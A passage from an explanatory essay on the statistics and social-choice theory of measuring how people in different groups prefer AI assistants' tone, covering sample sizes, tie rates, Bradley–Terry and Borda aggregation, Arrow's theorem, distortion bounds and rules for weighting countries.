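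Ranks can exaggerate differences in preference, because many lower-ranked models had nearly the same score and a small change could move them several places. Chance could cause such changes, since a typical model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of the roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons each group made. But chance affects the ranks for politics and ethnicity too, so it probably doesn't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large.

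However, these shifts may not reflect differences in taste between age groups. People picked their own topics, so younger and older people may have asked for different things, like the two countries in the earlier examples. The analysis adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics but not for topic.

The model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. The researchers checked this using tie rates and found that some combinations didn't fit, especially those of politics and ethnicity in Britain, where the largest departure was 8.5 percentage points. But some combinations were rare. Black supporters of the Reform UK party made only 26 comparisons. If their true tie rate were 10%, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so chance could easily produce a departure of 8.5 points.

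HUMAINE shows that a national average can hide differences between age groups. It covers two English-speaking countries, so it can't show whether age would still matter more than country or language in a study that included Japan and Brazil.

### What a high tie rate may mean

In HUMAINE, 10% of votes on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety. The researchers suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that people could not judge safety from the conversations they had. The second explanation seems more likely for many conversations, since a chat about football or recipes may never test whether an assistant is trustworthy.

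The question may also be too broad. A rater who finds one model more honest and the other more careful might reasonably call it a tie. To test this, a researcher could include a pair in which one response contains a dangerous mistake and tell the raters about it. If they still call it a tie, the problem is probably the question or the raters' attention. Offering "I can't tell" as well as "they are equally good" would also help.

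On communication style, the question closest to tone, 17% to 20% of ratings in every age group were ties, so most people had a preference. Overall ties rose with age, from 9.7% (ages 18 to 34) to 12.5% (55 and over). The researchers call this indecisiveness, but older people may have noticed the same differences and cared less about them.

Ties also increase the number of comparisons a study needs. At a tie rate of 65%, 100 comparisons produce 35 winners, while at 10% they produce 90. A researcher would therefore need about 2.6 times as many comparisons at the higher rate to collect the same number of winners.

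### How large a typical gap is

Suppose people in one country rate the warm response 4.0 out of 5 on average, and people in another rate it 3.7. Suppose also that ratings within each country have a standard deviation of 1.2, reflecting the large differences that earlier studies found between people from the same country. The gap is then 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 standard deviations.

If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will like the response more than a random person from the second about 57% of the time, so guessing a person's taste from their country would be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin.

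The number of people needed in each country to detect a gap of d standard deviations is about

n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

The 2.8 comes from two conventions. A study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a gap of 0.25, the formula gives about 250 people per country. With 100 people per country, the smallest gap a study can reliably detect is about 0.4, the limit mentioned earlier for the chatbot experiment.

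Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 50 people per country, a study has only about a 24% chance of detecting the 0.3-point gap. A measured gap must be at least 0.47 points to be statistically significant, so any study of this size that detects the gap will overstate it by more than half. Gelman and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust large effects in small subgroups.

Very large studies can detect differences too small to justify changing an assistant's tone. With 10,000 people per country, a researcher could reliably detect a gap of 0.05 points, even though a random person from the higher-scoring country would like the response more than a random person from the other country only 51% of the time.

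Votes require even more people, because a vote carries less information than a rating. If 64% of people in one country and 55% in another prefer the warm response, a researcher needs about 460 voters in each country to detect the difference reliably.

### Repeated votes by the same person

These calculations assume that each rating comes from a different person. If 100 people each rate ten responses, the study has 1,000 ratings but fewer than 1,000 independent opinions, because someone who likes warmth in one response will probably like it in the next. The equivalent number of independent ratings is roughly

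1,000 / (1 + 9r)

where r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person and 9 is the number of other ratings each person gives. If r is 0.3, the 1,000 ratings are worth about 270. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction, called clustered standard errors, that adjusts for this automatically. If people's ratings are unrelated, every rating counts in full, and if they are perfectly correlated, each person counts once.

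The correction works only if the researcher knows which ratings came from the same person. Zilinskas and colleagues could not use it for the French leaderboard, so their margins of error treat all votes as independent and may be too narrow. HUMAINE also let people take part more than once, but it averaged only slightly more than one comparison per person, so the problem is small there.

Another method is to shuffle the group labels, as Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues did in *GRASP* (2023), a study of offensive and unsafe text. For the café responses, a computer would keep each person's ratings together but randomly reassign people to the two countries, then measure the gap again. If 200 of 10,000 shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a gap about 2% of the time.

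Collecting several ratings per person is still worthwhile, because averaging them reduces momentary error. Suppose tastes have a standard deviation of 0.9 and momentary errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, which together give the spread of 1.2. If each person rates four similar responses, averaging the ratings halves the error to 0.4. The study then needs about 170 people per country instead of 250 to detect the 0.3-point gap.

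If 250 people in each country all judge the response to the same request for feedback on a café plan, the study can show that the countries differ about that response. To show that they differ about warmth in general, the researcher needs many requests and should account for the fact that ratings of the same request are related, as are ratings by the same person.

### Many comparisons

Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if there are no real differences, a researcher who runs eight independent tests has a 34% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result. With 20 tests, the chance is 64%. Comparing ten countries on a single question involves 45 pairs, and HUMAINE's 28 AI models, 22 groups and five questions make 3,080 possible group scores.

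The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 45 tests, a difference counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large about 0.1% of the time or less. This prevents most false alarms but misses more real differences. To detect a gap of 0.25 standard deviations, the study would need about 540 people per country instead of 250. A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without a correction, six with the milder one and five with Bonferroni.

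Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model usually makes such corrections unnecessary, because it already pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. They also doubt that two groups are ever exactly the same, and think it is more useful to ask which group scores higher and by how much. This approach suits ratings of tone, since Brazilians and Germans are unlikely to have identical tastes. But the argument depends on the model being roughly right, and it covers only the comparisons the researcher includes in the model.

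### Groups chosen after seeing the data

A researcher who finds no difference between countries in how raters judge emoji may look at women, then young women, then young women in cities, until some group seems to dislike them. Readers who see only the final comparison can't tell how many others showed no difference. Even effects that pass a careful analysis may not recur. In *Who and What?* (2026), two sets of judgments covered the same texts and came from similar mixes of raters, but only about half of the effects that passed the researchers' checks appeared in both.

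Sorting people by their votes is even riskier, because it can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose 200 people have no preference about tone and vote at random on ten pairs of responses. A researcher puts the half who chose warm responses most often in one group and the rest in another. The first group will have chosen warmth about 62% of the time and the second about 38%.

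Naming the groups and comparisons before collecting ratings avoids this problem. But researchers also need to find groups they did not expect, since people who share a taste may not share a country. They can look for these groups in half of the requests and test them on the other half. In the example above, both groups would choose the warm response about 50% of the time on the new requests. If the first group still chose it 62% of the time, the difference in taste would be real.

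## What is lost when different preferences become one score

Suppose a study has found lasting differences in taste. For feedback on the café plan, 60% of people prefer a warm response and 40% prefer a terse one with the same corrections, and all of them would choose the same way next week. A single score per response doesn't show who disagrees or how much the choice matters to each person. With three or more responses, the highest-scoring one may not be the one most people prefer.

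### What a Bradley–Terry score means when people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that voters share one scale, but a researcher can still fit it to votes from people who disagree. If every pair of responses gets the same number of votes, its scores rank the responses by their average share of wins. This rule is the Borda count, a voting method from eighteenth-century France. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that AI developers implicitly apply it when they train a model on pooled human preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics of Bradley–Terry to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it earlier.

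When the scores fit the votes as well as possible, each response's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the score, so a response with a larger actual share must have a higher score.

Now add a formal response to the other two. Suppose the 60% rank the three responses warm, terse, formal, and the 40% rank them terse, formal, warm. The shares of votes are then:

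| | Against warm | Against terse | Against formal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Terse | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Formal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The terse response comes first, 53 points ahead of the warm one on the usual leaderboard scale. The scores predict that the warm response would get 42% of the votes against the terse one, but it gets 60%. The Borda count gives weight to last-place rankings, and 40% of people rank the warm response last, while nobody ranks the terse one last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, which critics see as favouring bland responses. A widely acceptable tone may be a sensible choice if an assistant can have only one. But anyone who reads the leaderboard as a record of what most people prefer will wrongly conclude that most prefer the terse response to the warm one.

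The ranking also depends on how often each pair of responses is compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena uses Bradley–Terry scores because a response's share of wins ignores how strong its opponents were. That correction works when everyone shares one scale, but these raters don't. If the warm and terse responses were compared with each other ten times as often as either was compared with the formal one, the warm response would lead by 54 points, even if nobody's preferences changed.

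*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the scores as the preferences of a "mythical" user, the single person whose choices would best explain the pooled votes. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the mythical user in this example chooses terse over warm 58% of the time and warm over formal 78% of the time, whereas each real person either always chooses warm or never does.

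Several studies have looked for this problem in real votes, with mixed success. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena's overall ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes, even though the researchers computed the ranking from those same votes. But a 70% chance requires a rating lead of about 147 points, so the figure is low partly because the site often pairs models of similar quality.

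*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active users. The users' Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.043 with the overall ranking. When the researchers scored the same votes with the Elo system, which updates scores after each vote, about 30% of users had correlations of 0.5 or more. This difference suggests that many individual rankings are unreliable, so the 0.043 average probably exaggerates how much people's tastes differ.

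*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists pairs of models whose order depends on whether people wrote in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. Taste may explain some of these reversals, but one model may also write better Polish than the other. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) found that Bradley–Terry rankings of LMArena's models can fail a requirement called local stability. Roughly, it requires that no large group of users would prefer some model outside the top of the ranking to every model at the top.

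### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

In some populations, the majority has no favourite. Suppose three equally large groups rank the tones as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warm | Formal | Terse |
| B | Formal | Terse | Warm |
| C | Terse | Warm | Formal |

From best to worst, group A ranks the tones warm, formal, terse; group B ranks them formal, terse, warm; and group C ranks them terse, warm, formal. The groups are the same size, so two thirds of people prefer warm to formal, two thirds prefer formal to terse, and two thirds prefer terse to warm. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each person's ranking is consistent. Each tone wins half its votes overall, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, as it would if nobody cared about tone.

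*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that one score per response can reproduce the majority's choice in every pair only if there are no cycles, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if people rank them partly at random. With three people and three responses, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) contain a cycle. But an AI model can write millions of different responses to one request, which gives cycles many more chances to arise.

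A study of tone is usually in the opposite position, with a few tones and thousands of raters. In Liu and colleagues' model, if each tone is even slightly more popular than the next, the majorities in a large enough sample will follow the order of popularity, without a cycle. Cycles are also impossible if the tones lie on one scale, say from cold to warm, and everyone likes a tone less the further it is from their favourite. The middle rater's favourite then beats every other tone. Warm, formal and terse differ in more than one way, so they may not fit on such a scale.

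Cycles seem to matter little in votes on AI models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than those using a single scale. The single scale was inaccurate for closely related models, however. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes between them that had a winner, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But two café responses that differ only in tone are also near-copies, so scores from a wider leaderboard may understate how many people would choose one over the other.

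The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every way of combining rankings has some fault of this kind. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

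The Borda count breaks the condition that the ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. When the warm and terse responses were the only options, the warm one came first with 60% of the votes. Adding the formal response put the terse one first, although nobody had changed their preference between warm and terse.

Combining preferences can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, and some rules can be better than others. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two responses, and majority voting then meets all three conditions. With more responses, it rules out a rule that meets the conditions for every possible set of rankings, but one may still work well for the rankings people actually have, such as those along a single scale of warmth. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. If a researcher knows how strongly people feel, and can compare one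 person's feelings with another's, adding up everyone's utilities meets equivalent conditions.

Training an AI model can also break the condition about unanimous preferences. A leaderboard gives each response its own score, but developers also need scores for responses that nobody has rated, so they train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences from features that responses share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when comparing two responses, a simple reward model can give the lower score to the one every rater prefers, because the scores that best fit all the other comparisons put this pair in the wrong order.

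### How votes hide strength of preference

Utility is how good a response is for one person, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the people who prefer the warm response prefer it only slightly, while those who prefer the terse one feel strongly:

| | Share of people | Utility of warm | Utility of terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefer warm | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Strongly prefer terse | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
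| Average | | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The averages are 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.40 for warm and 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.66 for terse. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, warm wins with 60% of the votes, even though terse has the higher average.

But people don't always choose the response that is better for them. A common assumption is that their chance of choosing a response is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β (beta) measures how consistently they choose. With two responses, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula for a single person:

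P(chooses warm) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (utility of warm − utility of terse)))

The result of the vote depends on β:

| β | Chance of choosing warm among those who slightly prefer it | Chance among those who strongly prefer terse | Warm's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 31% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | almost 0% | 44% |
| 16 | 83% | almost 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 0% | 60% |

If the aim is the highest average utility, the terse response should win, and it does at β = 10. But the warm response wins when β is raised to 50, although everyone's utilities are unchanged.

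Noisy choices carry information about the strength of preferences because people with a slight preference often vote the other way, so their votes partly cancel out. When choices are very noisy, a person's chance of choosing warm is close to 0.5 + (β/4) × (utility of warm − utility of terse), so warm's share of the vote depends on the difference between the average utilities. At β = 1, this approximation gives 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.66) = 43.5%, and the exact figure is 43.9%. When choices are consistent, people with a utility gap of 0.1 vote for their preferred response every time, as do people with a gap of 0.8, so the vote count doesn't reflect the difference in strength. Noise helps only if it affects slight preferences more than strong ones, so random clicking doesn't help, because it weakens both equally.

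However, the average utilities cannot be calculated from the share of votes. Suppose β is 10, but now 40% of people prefer warm by 0.8 and 60% prefer terse by 0.27. Warm again gets 44% of the votes, but now has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited votes.

They also found that the Borda count does get the order right if, roughly, people's opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every response. That condition is doubtful for tone. In Huang, Xu and Hong's study, for instance, deeply emotional replies divided people much more than moderately emotional ones with almost the same average rating.

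With many responses, the Borda count records a little more about how strong preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages the percentile at which each person ranks a response. If a response is better for someone than 90% of the others, it counts as about 0.9 for that person, however large the differences in utility are. In their invented example, an assistant helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on their votes teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, while the poorer ones may never learn how they could afford to go. The researchers also warn that the opposite mistake, serving whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

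Asking each person more than once recovers some of the missing information. Suppose everyone votes on two similar pairs. With β = 10 and the utilities in the table, about 32% choose warm both times, 44% choose terse both times and 24% choose one of each. If everyone instead had the same mild preference for terse, with a 44% chance of choosing warm each time, the figures would be 19%, 31% and 49%. The two populations would look identical if each person voted only once. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population. Raters need to make a fresh decision each time, so the pairs can't be so similar that people repeat their last answer.

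### How large the loss can be

Theorists measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the option a rule chooses. In the example, the ratio is 0.66/0.40 = 1.65 when the warm response wins. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce in any population, and a distortion of 1 means the rule always chooses an option with the best achievable average utility.

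Gölz and colleagues calculated how low the distortion can be. They assumed that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1, votes once and chooses according to the formula above. Even with unlimited voters, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many responses to choose from. For the Borda count, and so for a Bradley–Terry leaderboard, the distortion is higher than this but no more than its square:

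| β | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Someone with a β of 5 chooses the better response 99% of the time when the two responses differ in utility by 1, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. In the worst case at β = 5, even the best rule delivers about 39% of the achievable average utility.

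The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a population whose votes don't show which response is best. Suppose β is 5 and there are 100 responses, one of which is full of jokes. For 2.5% of people, the jokey response has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from the jokey one. When the jokey response is compared with another, the few who love the jokes nearly always vote for it, while the rest vote almost at random but lean slightly the other way. The two effects cancel out, so every pair of responses splits the votes evenly. The jokey response has an average utility of about 0.025, 2.5 times the 0.010 of any other response, but no rule can identify it from the votes or do better than picking a response at random.

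The bound comes from the shape of the formula. Around a gap of zero, each unit of utility changes the chance of a vote by β/4, or 1.25 when β is 5. Over the full gap from 0 to 1, the chance changes by only 0.493, because it can't exceed 100%. Slight preferences can therefore count up to 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as much per unit as strong ones, which is exactly the bound for β = 5. The upper limit for the Borda count is the square of this bound because the rule compares two responses through their results against all the others, so the error can enter twice. Gölz and colleagues also found that a rule called maximal lotteries achieves the lowest possible distortion. It chooses among the responses at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice would beat it on average.

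On a leaderboard, the utility is how useful a model is to a random user with a random task. For large β, Gölz and colleagues' results mean that a lower-ranked model could be about β times as useful on average as the top-ranked one, or even more. If some pairs of models are compared more often than others, this ratio may have no limit. This concerns them because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. They proved what could happen but did not measure whether it has happened on any real leaderboard.

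### Whether the worst cases happen

The jokey example is a worst case that the rule allows, and it depends on a tiny group of people caring 100 times as much as everyone else. It doesn't show how much people lose under ordinary conditions, which is the more practical question.

Gölz and colleagues found that the worst-case loss is far greater for standard preference training than for leaderboards. Developers first train a reward model on people's votes, then train the AI model to write responses that score highly while staying close to how it wrote before. Suppose β is 5 and the model usually writes warm or jokey feedback and hardly ever plain feedback. Nearly all the votes, however, compare warm or jokey feedback with plain. For 97.5% of people, plain feedback has a utility of 1, warm 0.2 and jokey 0. The other 2.5% get 1 from jokey feedback and 0 from the other two. Jokey feedback then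 wins 3.1% of its votes against plain, and warm feedback wins 3.0%. The training can't make the model write much plain feedback without moving it too far from how it wrote before, so it pushes the model towards jokey feedback, which scores slightly higher than warm. Yet the average utility of warm feedback is 0.195, nearly eight times the 0.025 for jokey feedback. Gölz and colleagues proved that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

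Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the distortion in the example comes from a mismatch rather than from the training method, since people voted mostly on comparisons with plain feedback, which the model hardly ever wrote. They studied a version of the method that limits how extreme the rewards can be. If the responses people vote on have the same mix as those the model wrote before this training, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best any method can do, apart from a constant factor. If the mixes differ, in a representative case the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of how many times more common a response is in one mix than in the other. A tenfold mismatch gives a B of 2.3 and a thousandfold mismatch gives 6.9, so the distortion grows much more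 slowly than the mismatch.

This is more encouraging for developers who collect votes on their own model's recent responses than for those who reuse old votes on other models. But Oko and colleagues' results are also about worst cases. Even when the mixes match, the distortion they allow rises with β, so some loss is still possible under standard training, which their subtitle calls "decent".

Real preferences are a better guide than the theoretical worst case to how common large losses are. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated people's preferences from their choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses (the Community Alignment votes of 2,387 people). They then calculated how much average utility would be lost if a randomly chosen person decided each question.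 In theory this rule's losses have no limit, and the worst case is a small group with strong preferences facing a large majority with weak ones, but this pattern did not generally occur in their data. The rule lost 15.7% of the best achievable average for kidneys, 26.0% for AI responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems.

These figures measure the gain over choosing at random, so they can't be converted directly into distortion. They also apply to standard training only if raters always choose the response they prefer and every request gets the same mix of raters. Losing a quarter of the possible benefit for AI responses is significant, but much less severe than the worst cases allow. The votes were mostly about responses that expressed different values, and nobody has made the same calculation for tone.

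In the same data, the choices with the highest average utility left some people worse off than random choices would have. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for the best rule covers the population as a whole but not any particular group. A company could therefore use that rule for all its users and still serve one country very badly.

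### Comparing utility between people

All these averages assume that a utility of 0.8 means the same for one person as for another. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish this. Votes can't establish it because the formula for choices contains only the product of β and the utility gap. Someone who chooses the warm response 73% of the time may have a gap of 0.1 and a β of 10, or a gap of 0.5 and a β of 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated strength of preference from people's choices, so their method may treat consistent people as if they cared more.

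Ratings have a similar problem. Students in Changchun, for example, choose extreme answers more readily than students in Hong Kong. Anchors such as the descriptions of Ana and Ben help only if all respondents imagine the same level of happiness when they read about Ana.

The best-known argument for adding up utilities anyway is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use to justify their own calculations. If a group's preferences between risky options follow the standard rules of rational choice, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights or show how to compare one person's utilities with another's. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, we can divide that person's weight by ten and get the same sum.

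A developer who has to give everyone the same tone must still choose one, even if they refuse to compare people. Counting votes treats a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 0.8 as equally important. Supporters of voting can reply that its purpose is to give each person an equal say, not to measure how much anyone benefits. That is a good argument if an equal say is the aim, but it gives no reason to think that the winning tone leaves people better off on average.

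Other solutions that look neutral also assume how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. A researcher could rescale each person's utilities so that their favourite response scores 1 and their least favourite 0. With only two responses, this makes every preference equally strong, and the warm response wins by 60 to 40 again. Asking what people would pay for their preferred tone gives everyone the same unit, but richer people can pay more for the same benefit, so German tastes would probably count for more in a study of Germany and India. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose also carries information about how strong their preferences are. But some people are quicker than others, so response times would need the same kind of correction as ratings.

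Some rules require less comparison between people's utilities than an average does. Nash welfare, which Halpern and colleagues also discuss, multiplies the utilities instead of adding them. If we divide the utilities of everyone who prefers the terse response by ten, the warm response has the higher average, 0.364 against 0.336. The product still favours the terse response, because the division reduces both products by the same factor. But Nash welfare still requires a utility of zero to mean the same thing for everyone.

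A rough comparison of the two groups' rating scales is often enough. In the original example, choosing warm over terse gives those who prefer warm a weighted gain of 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 and those who prefer terse a weighted loss of 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. The terse response therefore has the higher average unless the people who prefer it exaggerate their feelings more than fivefold compared with the others. A researcher who finds that implausible can accept the result without knowing exactly how the scales compare. If the gain had been 0.20 and the loss 0.22, a difference in rating habits as large as that between Hong Kong and Changchun could have reversed the order.

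## Choosing a rule for combining the ratings and reporting the result

Most studies of tone collect votes without measuring how strongly people feel, but someone still has to decide which tone an assistant will use. Suppose 1,000 people in three countries each compare a warm response to the café plan with a terse one that makes the same corrections:

| | Share of raters | Share of population | Prefer warm | Prefer terse |
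|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Country B | 20% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Country C | 20% | 30% | 35% | 65% |

Several reasonable rules lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | Warm gets 58% | Warm |
| Count each country equally | Warm gets 50% | Tie |
| Weight countries by population | Warm gets 47% | Terse |
| Protect the worst-served country | Warm suits at least 35% in every country, terse at least 30% | Warm |
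| Give each country its majority's choice | 61% of people get the tone they prefer | Warm in A, terse in B and C |

### Weighting the countries

Under pooling, warm gets 0.60 × 70 + 0.20 × 45 + 0.20 × 35 = 58%. Pooling is the simplest rule, and its margin of error is only about 3 percentage points. But country A has 60% of the raters and 20% of the people, so warm wins largely because of where the researchers recruited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about models trained on the pooled judgements of unrepresentative contractors, which follow an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. Pooling is fair if the raters are a random sample of the people the score should represent.

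Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They repeatedly drew small groups of people from their British and American samples, let each group pick its highest-rated AI model, and calculated how well that model suited others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, and groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited people outside that part less well. In the American data, groups of 100 white people chose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse for people who were not white, which the population average alone would not have shown.

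Counting each country equally stops large countries from always deciding the tone, and it suits a researcher who wants to know how a response does in a typical country. But it gives each person in country A two and a half times as much influence as each person in country B.

Post-stratification to the population weights each country by its size. Votes from country A then count a third as much as they did in the pool, and those from country B count two and a half times as much. Warm gets 0.20 × 70 + 0.50 × 45 + 0.30 × 35 = 47%.

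Researchers may need to reweight groups within countries too. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), ratings of politeness differed by gender, education and, most of all, age. Suppose 160 of the 200 raters in country B are under 45, and that 40% of them prefer warm, compared with 65% of the 40 older raters. Together they give the 45% in the table. If half the country's adults are 45 or older, the corrected figure is 52.5%, and warm wins the three-country vote with 51%. But the 40 older raters now represent a quarter of the three-country population, and the margin of error on the 51% is nearly 5 points.

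HUMAINE, the study described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, reduces this problem by combining post-stratification with a hierarchical model. It calculates each AI model's score for the population as

θ + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)/√3

where θ is the model's overall score and the averages use each group's share in the census. Suppose θ is 0.20, and the age adjustments are +0.30 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and −0.30 for the old. If these groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the average age adjustment is −0.09. With nothing to add for ethnicity or politics, the score falls to 0.15. Because the model assumes that the three kinds of adjustment add up, the researchers need only the share of each age group, ethnic group and political group, not of every combination.

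A company may prefer to weight each country by its share of the company's users. If 40% of them live in country A, 40% in B and 20% in C, the warm option gets 53%. These weights make sense if the company wants to please its current customers. But if the assistant has always been warm, people who dislike warmth may already have left, and the remaining users will vote to keep it warm.

### Why statistics cannot choose the weights

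A researcher can get any result for the warm tone from 35% to 70% out of the same votes by changing how much each country counts. Recruiting more raters would make each country's percentage more precise, but the researcher would still have to choose the weights. Two statisticians could agree on every number in the first table and still recommend different tones if one wanted to count every person equally and the other wanted to count every country equally.

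One argument for particular weights comes from Harsanyi's theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a version with the extra condition that society treats everyone alike, which turns the weighted sum of utilities into an unweighted sum where each person counts once. This supports weighting countries by population rather than equally, but only if one accepts the condition. It also doesn't settle whether society includes everyone in the three countries or only people who use the assistant.

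Once someone has chosen the target population, they can use statistics to work out how to estimate its preferences well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) weights each subgroup by its share of the population, regardless of how many ratings it supplied. In the café study, the population-weighted result is 47% with a margin of error of 4 points, so the terse response's lead could be due to chance. If the researchers had chosen the weights first and recruited 200, 500 and 300 people from the three countries, the margin would have been 3 points with the same number of raters. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare rule to decide whose feedback to collect next.

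With three or more tones, researchers also have to choose how to combine votes within a group. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they train a reward model. The training then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, instead of by their average share of votes. In the earlier example with a formal response, keeping only the majority's choices would change the top-ranked tone from terse to warm.

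### Protecting the worst-served group

The worst-group rule scores each tone by the share of people it suits in the country where it is least popular. Warm's lowest share is 35%, in country C, and terse's is 30%, in country A, so the rule picks warm. Supporters of this rule worry that a group with unusual tastes will lose every vote, and they think no gain for the majority makes up for that.

The rule doesn't account for group size, so it would still pick warm if country A had only a thousand inhabitants. Its choice also depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Suppose country C has two equally populous regions, where 50% and 20% of people prefer warm. If the researcher treats them as separate groups, only 20% of people prefer warm in its worst group, and the rule picks terse.

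It is also sensitive to noise, because it relies on the two most extreme results. If the true percentages were those in the table, it would still pick terse in about one in ten studies of this size. The same problem affects training. MaxMin-RLHF, a widely used method, adjusts an AI model to suit whichever group it currently serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether this method still protects a minority that has supplied few ratings. It proposes instead to learn what groups have in common from everyone's ratings, much as a hierarchical model does.

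Nash welfare multiplies the groups' utilities, a compromise between judging by the average and judging by the worst-off group. If we treat each country's percentage as its utility, warm scores 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.110 and terse scores 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.107. Warm wins narrowly when each country counts equally, but weighting by population makes terse the winner.

Choosing the tone by coin toss before each conversation would protect the worst-served country better than always using either tone. Everyone would get their preferred tone half the time, so the figure in every country would be 50%. But people may find it unsettling if an assistant's tone changes between conversations, and always using the terse tone does slightly better across the whole population, at 53%.

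### Publishing separate rankings

A researcher can also publish each country's result without combining them. Someone launching an assistant only in country C needs to know that 65% of people there prefer terse responses, and has no use for an international average. Separate results also let readers calculate an average using their own weights.

But each country's result is less precise than the combined one. The margins of error are about 4 points in country A and 7 points in B and C, so the 55% majority for terse in country B could be due to chance. In the PRISM study's rankings, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa and another fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because even samples of 100 people put many different models first.

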